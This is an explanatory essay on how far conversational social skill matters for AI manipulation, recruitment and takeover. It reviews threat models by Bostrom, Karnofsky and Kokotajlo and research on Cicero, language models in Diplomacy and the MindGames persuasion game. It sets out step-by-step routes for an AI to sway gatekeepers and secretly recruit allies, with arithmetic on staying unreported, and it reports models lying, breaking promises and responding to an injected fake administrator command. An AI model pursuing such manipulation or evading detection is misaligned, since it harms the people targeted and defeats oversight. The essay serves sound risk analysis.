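# How much live social skill matters for AI manipulation and coalition-building

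## What live social skill is, and how it could lead to harm

Live social skill is the ability to read the other party, adapt what one says and build trust over several turns of conversation. Some researchers call it interactive social competence. People use it when they bargain over a house, calm an angry customer or talk a colleague into backing a plan. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now study it because, in several well-known accounts of how AI could do great harm, a system has to get people, or other AI systems, to do something for it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would do this mainly by talking to them.

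Writers on AI risk disagree about how well an AI would have to talk to cause harm. Some think persuasion could free a system from its makers' control. Others expect money, sheer numbers or people's everyday reliance on AI to free even a system with mediocre social skill. Developers have started to test for social skill, and Google DeepMind has a formal risk threshold for harmful manipulation. The disagreement matters for these tests because they give early warning only if the harm depends on that skill.

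### The four parts of the skill

Imagine an AI system whose plan requires a data-centre technician to leave one network port open overnight. It can reach her only by chat.

Reading a counterpart means working out what she knows, wants and fears from what she writes and what she leaves out. Her one-word answers might come from suspicion, or from tiredness at the end of a long shift. Adapting the appeal means acting on that reading. Urgency puts off a suspicious person, so the system would do better to drop it and offer her a maintenance ticket she can look up. Building trust takes longer than one conversation, because she will remember next week whether the system kept its promises and whether its story has changed. The system also has to resist her influence. She may argue back, or invent a colleague to see whether it claims to know him. Even a charming system will lose its own aim partway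 through if it drifts towards whatever the last speaker wanted.

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. It might read people well but remember nothing from one day to the next, or stay on friendly terms with someone for months but give in the first time they firmly refuse.

A story question with a fixed answer tests almost no live social skill. In the standard example, from child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. A child who correctly answers "the basket" shows some theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge and wishes to others. But the narrator has already done most of the interpretation by picking out the people who matter, reporting what each of them saw, and making it clear that the question is about a false belief. Sally cannot react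 to the answer by growing wary, changing the subject or lying. The child also doesn't have to say anything to her, so the question doesn't test planning theory of mind, which means choosing what to ask and tell someone based on a model of what they know and want. Stories of this type are also common in print, so a language model's training text may have included them.

Tests in which the other party can reply come closer to measuring live social skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on risk testing, describes two such set-ups. In one, a model tries to change the opinions of human participants through dialogue. In the other, one model, the "influencer", tries over several turns to shift the views of another, the "voter", on public issues. Researchers still cannot tell from a changed opinion which part of the skill produced it, or whether any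 part did, because a model can persuade people without modelling them well. A language model playing the voter may also change its view for reasons that would not apply to people.

### Persuasion, manipulation and recruitment

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. The distinction matters for morality, law and company policy, but it is a poor guide to how much effect a conversation has.

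In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for five to ten exchanges. The model had either a hidden aim that served its owner, such as making the user more dependent on it, a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim. Some versions also had a profile of the user to draw on. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. (A move from 50 to 58 is a shift of 8 percentage points, or pp.) The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for spotting manipulation or rating persuasive quality. The scores did not correlate with the size of the belief change.

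They also asked language models to predict how far each person's belief would shift. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be perfect, and some models consistently guessed too high or too low. The models did moderately well at a task close to reading a counterpart, though they were judging other systems' conversations and could not ask the person questions.

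Recruitment means getting another person or AI system to act on one's behalf, not just to agree with a claim. A person may agree and do nothing, or may rent a server for a stranger because the pay is good, even while thinking the stranger's cause is absurd. A system could therefore be good at persuasion and bad at recruitment, or the reverse, so rating people's agreement from 0 to 100 doesn't measure how well it recruits. A coalition forms when several parties coordinate towards an aim that none could reach alone. Its members can include AI agents, which are language models that take actions with tools over many steps, often without a person approving each one.

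### Swaying the few people who hold a decision

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system could come to cause a given harm. The best-known early threat model in which talk is a route to power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer others towards a course of action. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

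His standard case is a system on an isolated computer whose human gatekeepers can connect it to the internet. He also has it persuading states and organisations. In general form the route runs like this:

1. The system finds out who holds the decision: the engineers who can grant network access, say, or the few officials who can approve a contract.
2. It gets a channel to them. Often it has one already, because they use it for their work.
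3. Over a number of exchanges it learns what each of them would accept as a good reason, and becomes a source they listen to.
4. It presents the choice in such a way that each of them approves.
5. It keeps them from changing their minds until a reversal would no longer help.

The last three steps draw on every part of live social skill. The targets are also fixed, so if the one engineer with the authority refuses, the system cannot move on to a more gullible one, and refusing may make her look harder at everything it has said. This is why an extra signature from somebody the system never talks to would be such a difficult obstacle for it.

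The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, disputes Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis argues that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without any such effect. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. The elephant has a far larger brain, but mice get along without obeying it. If so, a very intelligent system might still fail to persuade a stubborn gatekeeper. Bostrom has a partial reply, which is that some skills can produce others. He thinks a system that excels at AI research might build the social skills it lacks. If he is right, the social clumsiness of today's systems is only weak reassurance about their successors.

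### Recruiting allies who act for the system

The other threat model starts from a system that has no particular gatekeeper to win over and looks for helpers wherever it can find them. Holden Karnofsky describes it in the essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*. He imagines that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it, and that these copies coordinate against people. Their weak point is that humans can switch off the servers. So they need property of their own, and for that they recruit human allies, by manipulation, lies, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. The allies rent servers and buy buildings in their own names, which makes the operation hard for the authorities to spot. Step by step:

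1. The system looks for people with a reason to help, such as a grievance, a debt, an ambition or an attachment to the system itself.
2. It approaches them with an offer, a threat or a false story.
3. Those who accept do a small job first, then larger ones.
4. Their money, access and contacts bring in further allies.
5. The allies stay loyal and quiet until the coalition is strong enough to do without secrecy.

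The post *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* tentatively objects that Karnofsky's picture seems to leave out geopolitics and the general messiness of the world. Rival governments and feuding companies would give people motives to help an AI that tried to recruit them, but would also employ people whose job is to notice such attempts.

The historical argument for this route comes from the conquistadors. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), argues that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. In May 1521 he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, most of them from peoples who had their own quarrel with the Aztecs. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory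 with 168 soldiers, promised peace, seized the emperor at a meeting, and then allied with some of the Inca generals. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men, and took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo argues that technology alone does not explain how Cortés conquered Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered it if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. In his view, the missing factor is "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which the invaders owed to experience that the locals lacked. They knew which promises they could break and how to bring local groups over to their side. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey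 you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a small force can grow.

Readers objected strongly, above all about disease. Matthew Barnett argued that the American empires fell mainly because epidemics had wrecked them, and that their fall is therefore weak evidence about how a healthy civilisation would fare. Kokotajlo added a caveat that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best counterexample is Afonso, whose success involved neither plague nor civil war. But Barnett pointed out that Afonso took ports, not empires, and other readers credited Portuguese ships with more of his success than Kokotajlo had. Kokotajlo opens the essay by warning that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

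A commenter on the talk pointed out that many of the peoples of Mexico were enemies of one another and looked for allies themselves. If the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, already wanted the Aztecs beaten, then he mainly needed to turn up, look strong and avoid insulting anyone important. He also benefited from seeming to represent a great empire overseas, which Kokotajlo grants may have been crucial in getting him an audience. The cases clearly show that a small force can win through allies, but they are much weaker evidence that it can win those allies by talking.

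*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, including "political strategy". It has separate entries for persuasion and manipulation, which includes getting people to do unethical things, and for deception, which includes predicting how a lie will affect the person who hears it. It defines political strategy as the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence, in settings with many actors and a rich social context. But its example is a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs or political negotiations. This is another fixed-answer test, though a harder one, and a model could do very well on it without being able to conduct a negotiation.

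### Bottleneck, multiplier or side issue

Three positions on the importance of live social skill run through this literature, though few writers state theirs outright.

One view is that live social skill is the bottleneck, so a system without it fails whatever else it can do. Hardly anyone defends this for every case. Bostrom comes closest, but only for an isolated system that cannot hack its way out and can influence only its gatekeepers. Elsewhere he retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which a superintelligent system needs one person on the internet to receive some packages and follow simple instructions. Bostrom remarks that finding and fooling such a person takes no more than ordinary human ability, which counts against the bottleneck view.

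Kokotajlo holds that social skill multiplies other advantages. He thinks an AI would need some technical edge and about as much cunning, relative to its opponents, as Cortés had relative to his, but not the ability to talk anyone into anything. Shevlane and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, likewise expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. They distinguish capability, what a system can do when asked or pushed, from propensity, what it tends to do unasked. They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. A middling persuasion score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else the model can do. They add that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing capability, so a human swindler could do the persuading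 for a model that does it poorly.

That last remark points towards the view that skill matters little compared with reach, access and people's dependence on AI. Karnofsky leans this way. He says that the danger does not depend on powers far beyond human ones, and that what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people. The experiment by Shen and colleagues gives this view some indirect support, since manipulative technique did not track belief change. So does an earlier study they cite, by Sabour and colleagues, in which a model with only a hidden aim moved people towards harmful choices almost as well as one with explicit psychological tactics. Access on a large scale already exists, as Shen and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million. The support from the two studies is thin, though, because the most skilled persuaders may leave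 no recognisable tactic in the transcript, and neither result covers recruitment.

Which of these positions is right determines whether live social skill is a precursor, meaning a measurable ability that the harm requires and that appears before the harm becomes possible. If the skill is a bottleneck, testing for it can give early warning, but if reach and dependence cause the harm instead, the same test could show nothing unusual before the harm occurs.

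### Secret recruitment in numbers

The answer also depends on whether the system has to hide. As an invented example, suppose a system needs five secret allies, each approach carries a 2% risk that the person reports it, and a single report ends the attempt. If 5% of the people it approaches agree, it needs about 100 approaches, and the chance that nobody reports it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If half agree, it needs about 10 approaches, and the chance rises to 82%. In general, if a system needs *k* allies, succeeds with a share *p* of its approaches and runs a risk *r* of being reported each time, its chance of staying hidden is about (1 − *r*)^(*k*/*p*).

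| Share who agree (invented) | Approaches needed for five allies | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 13% |
| 10% | 50 | 36% |
| 20% | 25 | 60% |
| 50% | 10 | 82% |
| 100% | 5 | 90% |

The table uses the average number of approaches. A clumsy recruiter sometimes finds five allies early by luck, and allowing for this raises the 13% to 18% but leaves the 82% unchanged.

Most of the gain comes at the low end. Raising a recruiter's success rate from 5% to 20% increases the chance of staying hidden by 47 pp, while going from a good recruiter to one whom nobody refuses adds about 9 pp. So a system could be dangerous on this route without Bostrom's superpower, and a test only for superhuman persuasion would give a warning after most of the danger had arrived. Knowing whom not to ask is also part of reading people, and avoiding reports matters as much as being persuasive.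 A recruiter who succeeds 5% of the time but whose targets report it only 0.2% of the time also stays hidden in 82% of attempts.

An open mass campaign can make up for a lack of skill with volume. A system that wants 5,000 people to sign a petition can send 10,000 messages at a 50% success rate or 100,000 at 5%, and sending ten times as many messages is easy for a machine. Complaints may make the campaign look bad, but they do not end it. Skill matters when a campaign must stay secret, because every extra approach is another chance of exposure, so volume cannot make up for a low success rate.

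Skill matters even more when an AI system must persuade specific people whose approval it needs. If three officials must all agree and each independently has a 50% chance of giving way, the system succeeds once in eight tries. At 5% each, it succeeds once in 8,000, and it would be unlikely to get a second try.

Keeping allies' trust takes longer than getting them to agree. If each of the five allies has a 2% chance of confessing in any given month, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is only 30%.

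Two of these assumptions may not hold. First, a single report may not end secret recruitment, because the recipient might ignore it, or the system might write under a hundred names that nobody connects. Secret recruitment would then start to resemble the mass campaign. Second, things other than conversation can raise the success rate, such as money or an old grudge, as with the Tlaxcalans. A system that millions of people already confide in could also search its records for the five people most likely to agree before it approached anyone.

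## Alliances in the board game Diplomacy: talk or tactics?

Diplomacy is a board game about making and breaking alliances, first sold in 1959. Seven players play European powers on the eve of the First World War, and whoever controls more than half of the map's 34 supply centres wins. There are no dice, and the powers start out roughly equal, so a player who wants to grow usually has to persuade another player to help. That makes the game an obvious test of whether an AI system can gather allies. It is also convenient for researchers, because players give orders after they talk, so researchers can compare what a player said with what the player then did.

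### A support order and its betrayal

Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. All players then submit their orders simultaneously, one for each army or fleet, and no promise is binding. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. An attack succeeds only if it has more units behind it than the defence has. One of the attacking side's units may belong to another player, but that unit must use its turn to support the attack.

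In an example from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), England offers to support a German fleet's move into Sweden, from where Germany could go on to take St Petersburg from Russia. If a Russian fleet is in Sweden, the German fleet in the neighbouring Skagerrak cannot dislodge it alone. With support from the English fleet in Norway, Germany attacks with a strength of two against one and takes Sweden.

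Either partner can cheat. England can promise support and send its fleet somewhere else. The German attack then fails, and Russia sees that Germany tried it. Or Germany can agree to the plan and secretly ask Russia to support a German attack on Norway instead. The English fleet then stays in Norway to support a move Germany never makes, and England loses Norway two against one. England learns of this only when the players reveal their orders.

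### How Cicero planned and talked

Cicero was an AI system that Meta built to play the full game in English against people. It had two main parts, a planner that chose the moves and a language model that wrote messages to match them (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

The planner started from a model that imitated human players. Given the board and the conversation so far, this model estimated how likely each move was, so if England had just promised to withdraw a fleet, a withdrawal became more likely. The planner then adjusted the estimates for self-interest. It assumed that each player tries to maximise

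*U* = *u* − *λD*

Here *u* is the value the player can expect from a way of playing, *D* measures how far that way of playing departs from what the imitation model predicts, and *λ* is the weight on that departure. The larger *λ* is, the more closely the planner's predictions follow what people usually do after such a conversation, rather than whatever has the highest expected value for them.

In an invented example, the imitation model gives England an 85% chance of keeping its promise and a 15% chance of attacking, but an attack would be worth 0.1 more to England. In a single step of the calculation, the odds that England keeps its word are (0.85/0.15) × *e*^(−0.1/*λ*). The chance that it does so is 68% if *λ* is 0.1 and 17% if *λ* is 0.03. Cicero doubted a promise more when the other player had more to gain by breaking it, without separately judging whether the message was a lie.

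Cicero predicted everyone's moves, then chose its own best reply, and it replanned whenever it sent or received a message. It used a much smaller *λ* for its own choice, so conversation influenced its predictions of other players' moves more than its own moves.

The language model was small even for 2022, with 2.7 billion parameters, and was trained on the 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. The planner gave it the moves Cicero actually planned to make that turn and the moves it was trying to get the recipient to make, chosen from those the recipient seemed likely to make. The model wrote messages about these moves, and filters then removed any that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

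In a test game against one of its makers, Cicero was playing France and wanted Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. Cicero told Turkey to take Serbia and Rome instead, but Turkey called them impossible targets. Cicero then listed the fleet moves that would capture Rome by autumn, and Turkey agreed that these were good ideas. Cicero persuaded Turkey with a plan that Turkey could check on the board, without using flattery or pressure. Its makers chose this example to show Cicero at its best.

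So Cicero could predict other players' next moves, adapt its proposals to them, and turn down offers that would leave it exposed, but it did not plan how to build trust. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, and that it had little control over subtler uses of talk, such as asking questions or revealing information at a chosen moment.

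Cicero still did very well in an online league, where it played 40 games between August and October 2022 with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The researchers did not tell opponents they were facing an AI. No player voiced a suspicion during a game, and one did afterward.

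### The case for tactics

The league results cannot separate the effects of good talk from those of good moves. To try to separate them, Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators translate 8,878 messages from human games into a formal notation that records who proposes to do what. About half the messages, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no move. The researchers used the annotated messages to train software that extracts proposed moves from new conversations.

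The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four paid human players in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Before each round of talks, the humans entered their planned moves, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans too. A player counted as persuaded if they made a move that they had not planned and that another player had suggested. For example, if Germany had planned to sail to the North Sea but went to Sweden at England's suggestion, England had persuaded Germany. A player counted as breaking a commitment if they announced or agreed to a move and did not make it.

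| Who wrote to whom | Persuasion attempts that worked | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though it was only about half as persuasive with humans as they were with one another. It also broke its word less often than they did. Humans swayed Cicero less than a tenth of the time, compared with a fifth of the time when they tried to sway one another.

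A further experiment used no human players. Seven copies of Cicero played each other in 180 games, and only three of the copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies that sent messages about moves did best, but their expected gain over copies that sent random messages was only 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could easily have been chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication.

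### Whether the measures support that conclusion

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had the same chance. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time. Cicero also averaged more centres than humans did in all seven countries. As Austria, for example, it ended with an average of 7.9, compared with 1.0 for humans. Cicero was clearly the stronger player, but these results don't show how much its talk contributed.

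The comparison of persuasiveness is harder to interpret because these players knew there were bots at the table. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other humans, although Cicero was more reliable than the humans were. They also deliberately lied in about 5% of what they wrote to Cicero, compared with 2% of what they wrote to each other. Some of Cicero's failures may therefore reflect distrust of a machine more than anything it wrote. The same messages might have worked better in the 2022 league, where Cicero passed for human.

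The measure also misses most of the effect of trust. Players recorded their plans at the start of each turn, after conversations in earlier turns had already shaped them. If Italy spends three turns convincing Austria that their border is safe, Austria will plan to leave it unguarded, and Italy gets no credit for persuasion. The software looked back only one message, and it could not detect a false promise of alliance unless the promise named a move. About half of the broken commitments it flagged were false alarms. Cicero also tended to propose moves that the recipient already seemed likely to make, which may have lowered its score, since agreeing to a move one had already planned does not count as being persuaded.

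In the games without humans, seven copies of one program share a planner, so they rely less on messages to predict one another. A more telling test would restrict Cicero's language and have it play people. Wongkamjan and colleagues list that only as a future experiment of five to ten games.

Their data show that a system can beat most people at Diplomacy while being less persuasive than they are from one move to the next. This counts against the view that exceptional persuasiveness is a bottleneck. The data don't show that Cicero could have won without sending messages, or with messages that made no sense.

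Some evidence suggests that talk matters among humans. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from human games and compared them with the supply centres each player gained in a year. Talk about moves had the strongest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also negotiated more than losers who held the same number of centres. But these correlations are weak, and good players may do more of everything. The kind of talk most strongly correlated with gains was also the most tactical, which fits the Tunis conversation.

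Diplomacy has a social side even when players can't talk. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an earlier program that was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy without talk but did poorly against several humans, because it had not learned the habits that human allies expect. Meta later built Diplodocus for the silent version of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that players in this version have to infer one another's intentions from moves on the board. A system can be a good partner in this sense without exchanging messages, an ability that neither "talk" nor "tactics" quite describes.

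### General-purpose models at the board

Cicero was trained specifically for Diplomacy, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary language models with no special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak model. The score combined years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 40.6. The weakest model scored 29.4.

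When the researchers banned talking, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points (indistinguishable from zero) to 3.1. They suggest that when talking was allowed, o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. With 20 games per condition, this is only a hint that friendships can hurt a strong player's results.

The language model Devstral-Small tended to leave its units in place. After the researchers rewrote its prompt to demand attacks, it won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. The new prompt worked by changing how the model moved its units, and it included no coaching in persuasion.

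Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises made by four models and check them against the models' next orders. On average, the models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. They mostly kept promises to stay out of a fight, but broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models weighed what they would give up, since supporting an ally ties up a unit. But the same models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong when they did, and the check counted any failure to act as a broken promise. Some of the broken promises were therefore probably due to incompetence rather than treachery, though the ally went without support either way.

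Later work suggests that newer models also make unreliable promises, and that they do so outside Diplomacy. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models announce a move in simple one-round games and then choose in private. The models broke their word in about 57% of scenarios, and when they did, most of them usually showed no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Players have no reason to protect a reputation in a single round, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would treat a long-term ally.

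The newer evidence is weakest on whether messages changed what other players did. Duffy and colleagues put Turkey in a position where all six other powers, played by the model Mistral-Small, regarded it as an enemy, and gave it one round of talks to improve relations. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command inserted into the message succeeded 31% of the time, but this exploits a weakness of language models and would mean nothing to a human player. Duffy and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if a power changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to something milder. They did not check whether that power stopped attacking.

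Reliability again seems to have mattered more than eloquence in a two-player war game. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 ranked first, undefeated in seven matches, and attributes this to consistent play. The models could send each other free messages, and 28% of those sent by losing players near the end were threats they could not carry out.

### What the game leaves out

Tactical strength can substitute for social skill in Diplomacy because other players can benefit from it. A player who sees the best attack on Rome can propose it to Turkey, and Turkey can judge the proposal without liking or trusting that player. Outside the game, money, working software or access to a network could also substitute for social skill. Cortés may have won over the Tlaxcalans in much the same way. But in the games that Duffy and colleagues ran, relations usually soured as a player's forces grew.

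But the rules also remove much of what makes recruitment hard. All seven players know that the others want supply centres, so nobody has to find out what a stranger cares about. They have all agreed to negotiate, and most of them need an ally. A data-centre technician hasn't agreed to negotiate and may not need anything the system can offer. If a player rejects Cicero's suggestion, Cicero can make another next turn, but someone who turns down a secret recruiter may report the attempt.

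Newer games test secrecy more directly. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a hidden "evil" team has to bluff the majority, and he describes them carrying out elaborate schemes together. But the rules tell the evil players who their teammates are, so they never have to recruit anyone. Players in these games also don't risk a job or a prison sentence by helping. A fast game of Diplomacy lasts only two or three hours, too short to show whether an ally would still keep the secret a month later.

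## A persuasion game that hides what the other person wants

The conversation game MindGames, unlike Diplomacy, tests whether a persuader can find out what the other person wants and already knows. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game, in which the persuader sometimes sees a list of the other player's wishes and sometimes has to ask. The scripted opponent responded only to facts and direct questions, and language models did badly against it whenever they had to ask. The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), also used people as opponents, and against them the model did at least as well as human persuaders.

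### Three proposals and nine facts

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, so there are nine facts about their effects. In one scenario, the proposals concern AI policy, and the three things are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts and the target knows five. Each player has their own likes and dislikes, and the persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite proposal.

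In the example below, the persuader wants proposal A. The target values safety, speed and trust equally, so it counts +1 for each rise and −1 for each fall. The target doesn't know the four facts in bold, which come from an example by Moore and colleagues. The other five facts were invented to complete the example.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | **rises** | no effect |
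| B | no effect | **rises** | **rises** |
| C | **falls** | rises | no effect |

The target's choice depends on how many of the missing facts it hears:

| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie it keeps its first choice) |
| A raises speed, C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

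So the persuader wins by disclosing two facts, but would lose by disclosing all of them. Praising A isn't enough, because the target also needs a reason to give up C. Which two facts work depends on the target's tastes. If this target disliked fast development, learning that A speeds it up would count against A.

Every game has two facts that win, two that spoil the win and five that the target already knows. A persuader who picks *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

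*P* = (7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*]

The first factor is the chance of never picking a spoiling fact. The bracket is the chance that both winning facts are picked from the remaining seven. The result peaks at 7.5% when *n* is 6. Moore and colleagues set a higher chance level of 10% for their first experiment.

### A bot that answers only what it is asked

In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see the target's likes and dislikes and the five facts the target knows, so one well-chosen message can win the game. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader sees neither, so winning takes planning theory of mind in a fairly pure form. The persuader has to realise that the target may want something different, ask what it knows and likes, judge when it has heard enough, and only then choose what to disclose.

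The first target was a bot with scripted replies. GPT-4o sorted each incoming message by whether it disclosed a fact, asked what the target knew, or asked what it preferred, and the bot replied accordingly. The bot accepted every fact and answered every question truthfully, but it volunteered no information. Flattery and urgency had no effect on it.

Moore and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that reasons in text before it answers, play about 200 games in each condition. They compared its results with the human results from the 2025 paper, in which 124 people played 202 hidden and 199 revealed games. These participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

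In the hidden condition, o3 won 6% of its games and people won 29%. In the revealed condition, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. Both gaps are far too large to be luck. A persuader who disclosed five facts at random would win about 7% of the time, so o3 did about as well as random disclosure in the hidden condition. People did no better when they could see the target's tastes, which suggests that many of them struggled with the game itself. Some people never won and others won every time, and Moore and colleagues (2025) suspected that participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions.

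The difference in the hidden condition came partly from how much o3 and the human players asked and disclosed. On average o3 asked 4.7 questions per game and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 and disclosed 2.5. Timing also mattered. In one hidden game, o3 opened by saying that proposal A would speed up development and raise public trust. The target disliked both, so o3 had given it two reasons to reject A before asking about its preferences in the fourth message. o3 then claimed that some effects were much bigger than others, but the game assigns them no sizes, and the target, a bot, ignored the claim. In another game, a successful human player asked the target what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked before bringing up any facts.

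### People in place of the bot

In the second experiment, people took the role of the target and acted on tastes that the researchers assigned to them, with a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those tastes. The researchers recruited 152 people and collected 413 games. They excluded 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't match the assigned tastes, which left 184. They had planned to collect 200 games per condition, but so many participants dropped out that the researchers halved that number before looking at the data.

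In the third experiment, targets used their own values. They answered a survey beforehand about whether they would like each thing to rise or fall, and persuaders in the revealed condition saw their answers. A persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about. The experiment had 79 participants, who produced 422 games. The researchers excluded 52 unfinished games and 224 in which the target's first choice did not fit the survey answers, which left 146.

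| Target | Condition | o3 won | Human persuaders won | Games (o3, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | about 200, 202 |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | about 200, 199 |
| People with assigned tastes | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| People with assigned tastes | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |

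When the targets were people, o3 scored higher than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but its leads in the two hidden conditions could easily be due to chance. The strongest evidence is for its lead in the revealed condition with assigned tastes (*p* = 0.005). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 tries, and the lead remains statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

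The 94% win rate comes from only 18 games, 17 of them wins, because the researchers excluded the other 65 finished games in that group. The lead over human persuaders has a *p* of 0.013 before the correction and 0.051 after it, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3's lead over people in persuading targets with their own values became significant in both the revealed and hidden conditions. But its apparent gain from seeing the target's values, from 43% to 94%, was no longer significant. Neither version of the analysis is clearly right. The exclusions depended on a choice that targets made before anyone spoke to them, so o3 cannot have caused the exclusions. But if a target's first choice contradicted the survey, the survey may have got their values wrong, in which case the "revealed" information misled the persuader. In both versions,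 o3 was no worse than an ordinary person at persuading people, even when it could not see what they wanted.

### Winning without asking

With people, o3 all but stopped asking questions. These are the averages per game in the hidden condition:

| Target | o3: questions | o3: facts | Humans: questions | Humans: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People with assigned tastes | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
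| People with their own values | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. They think o3 associates certain kinds of message with success but has no working model of how a person's beliefs and wishes lead to a choice. Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions when the target was a person rather than the bot. They seem to have tried to work out what the target believed and wanted mainly when they could not persuade the bot otherwise.

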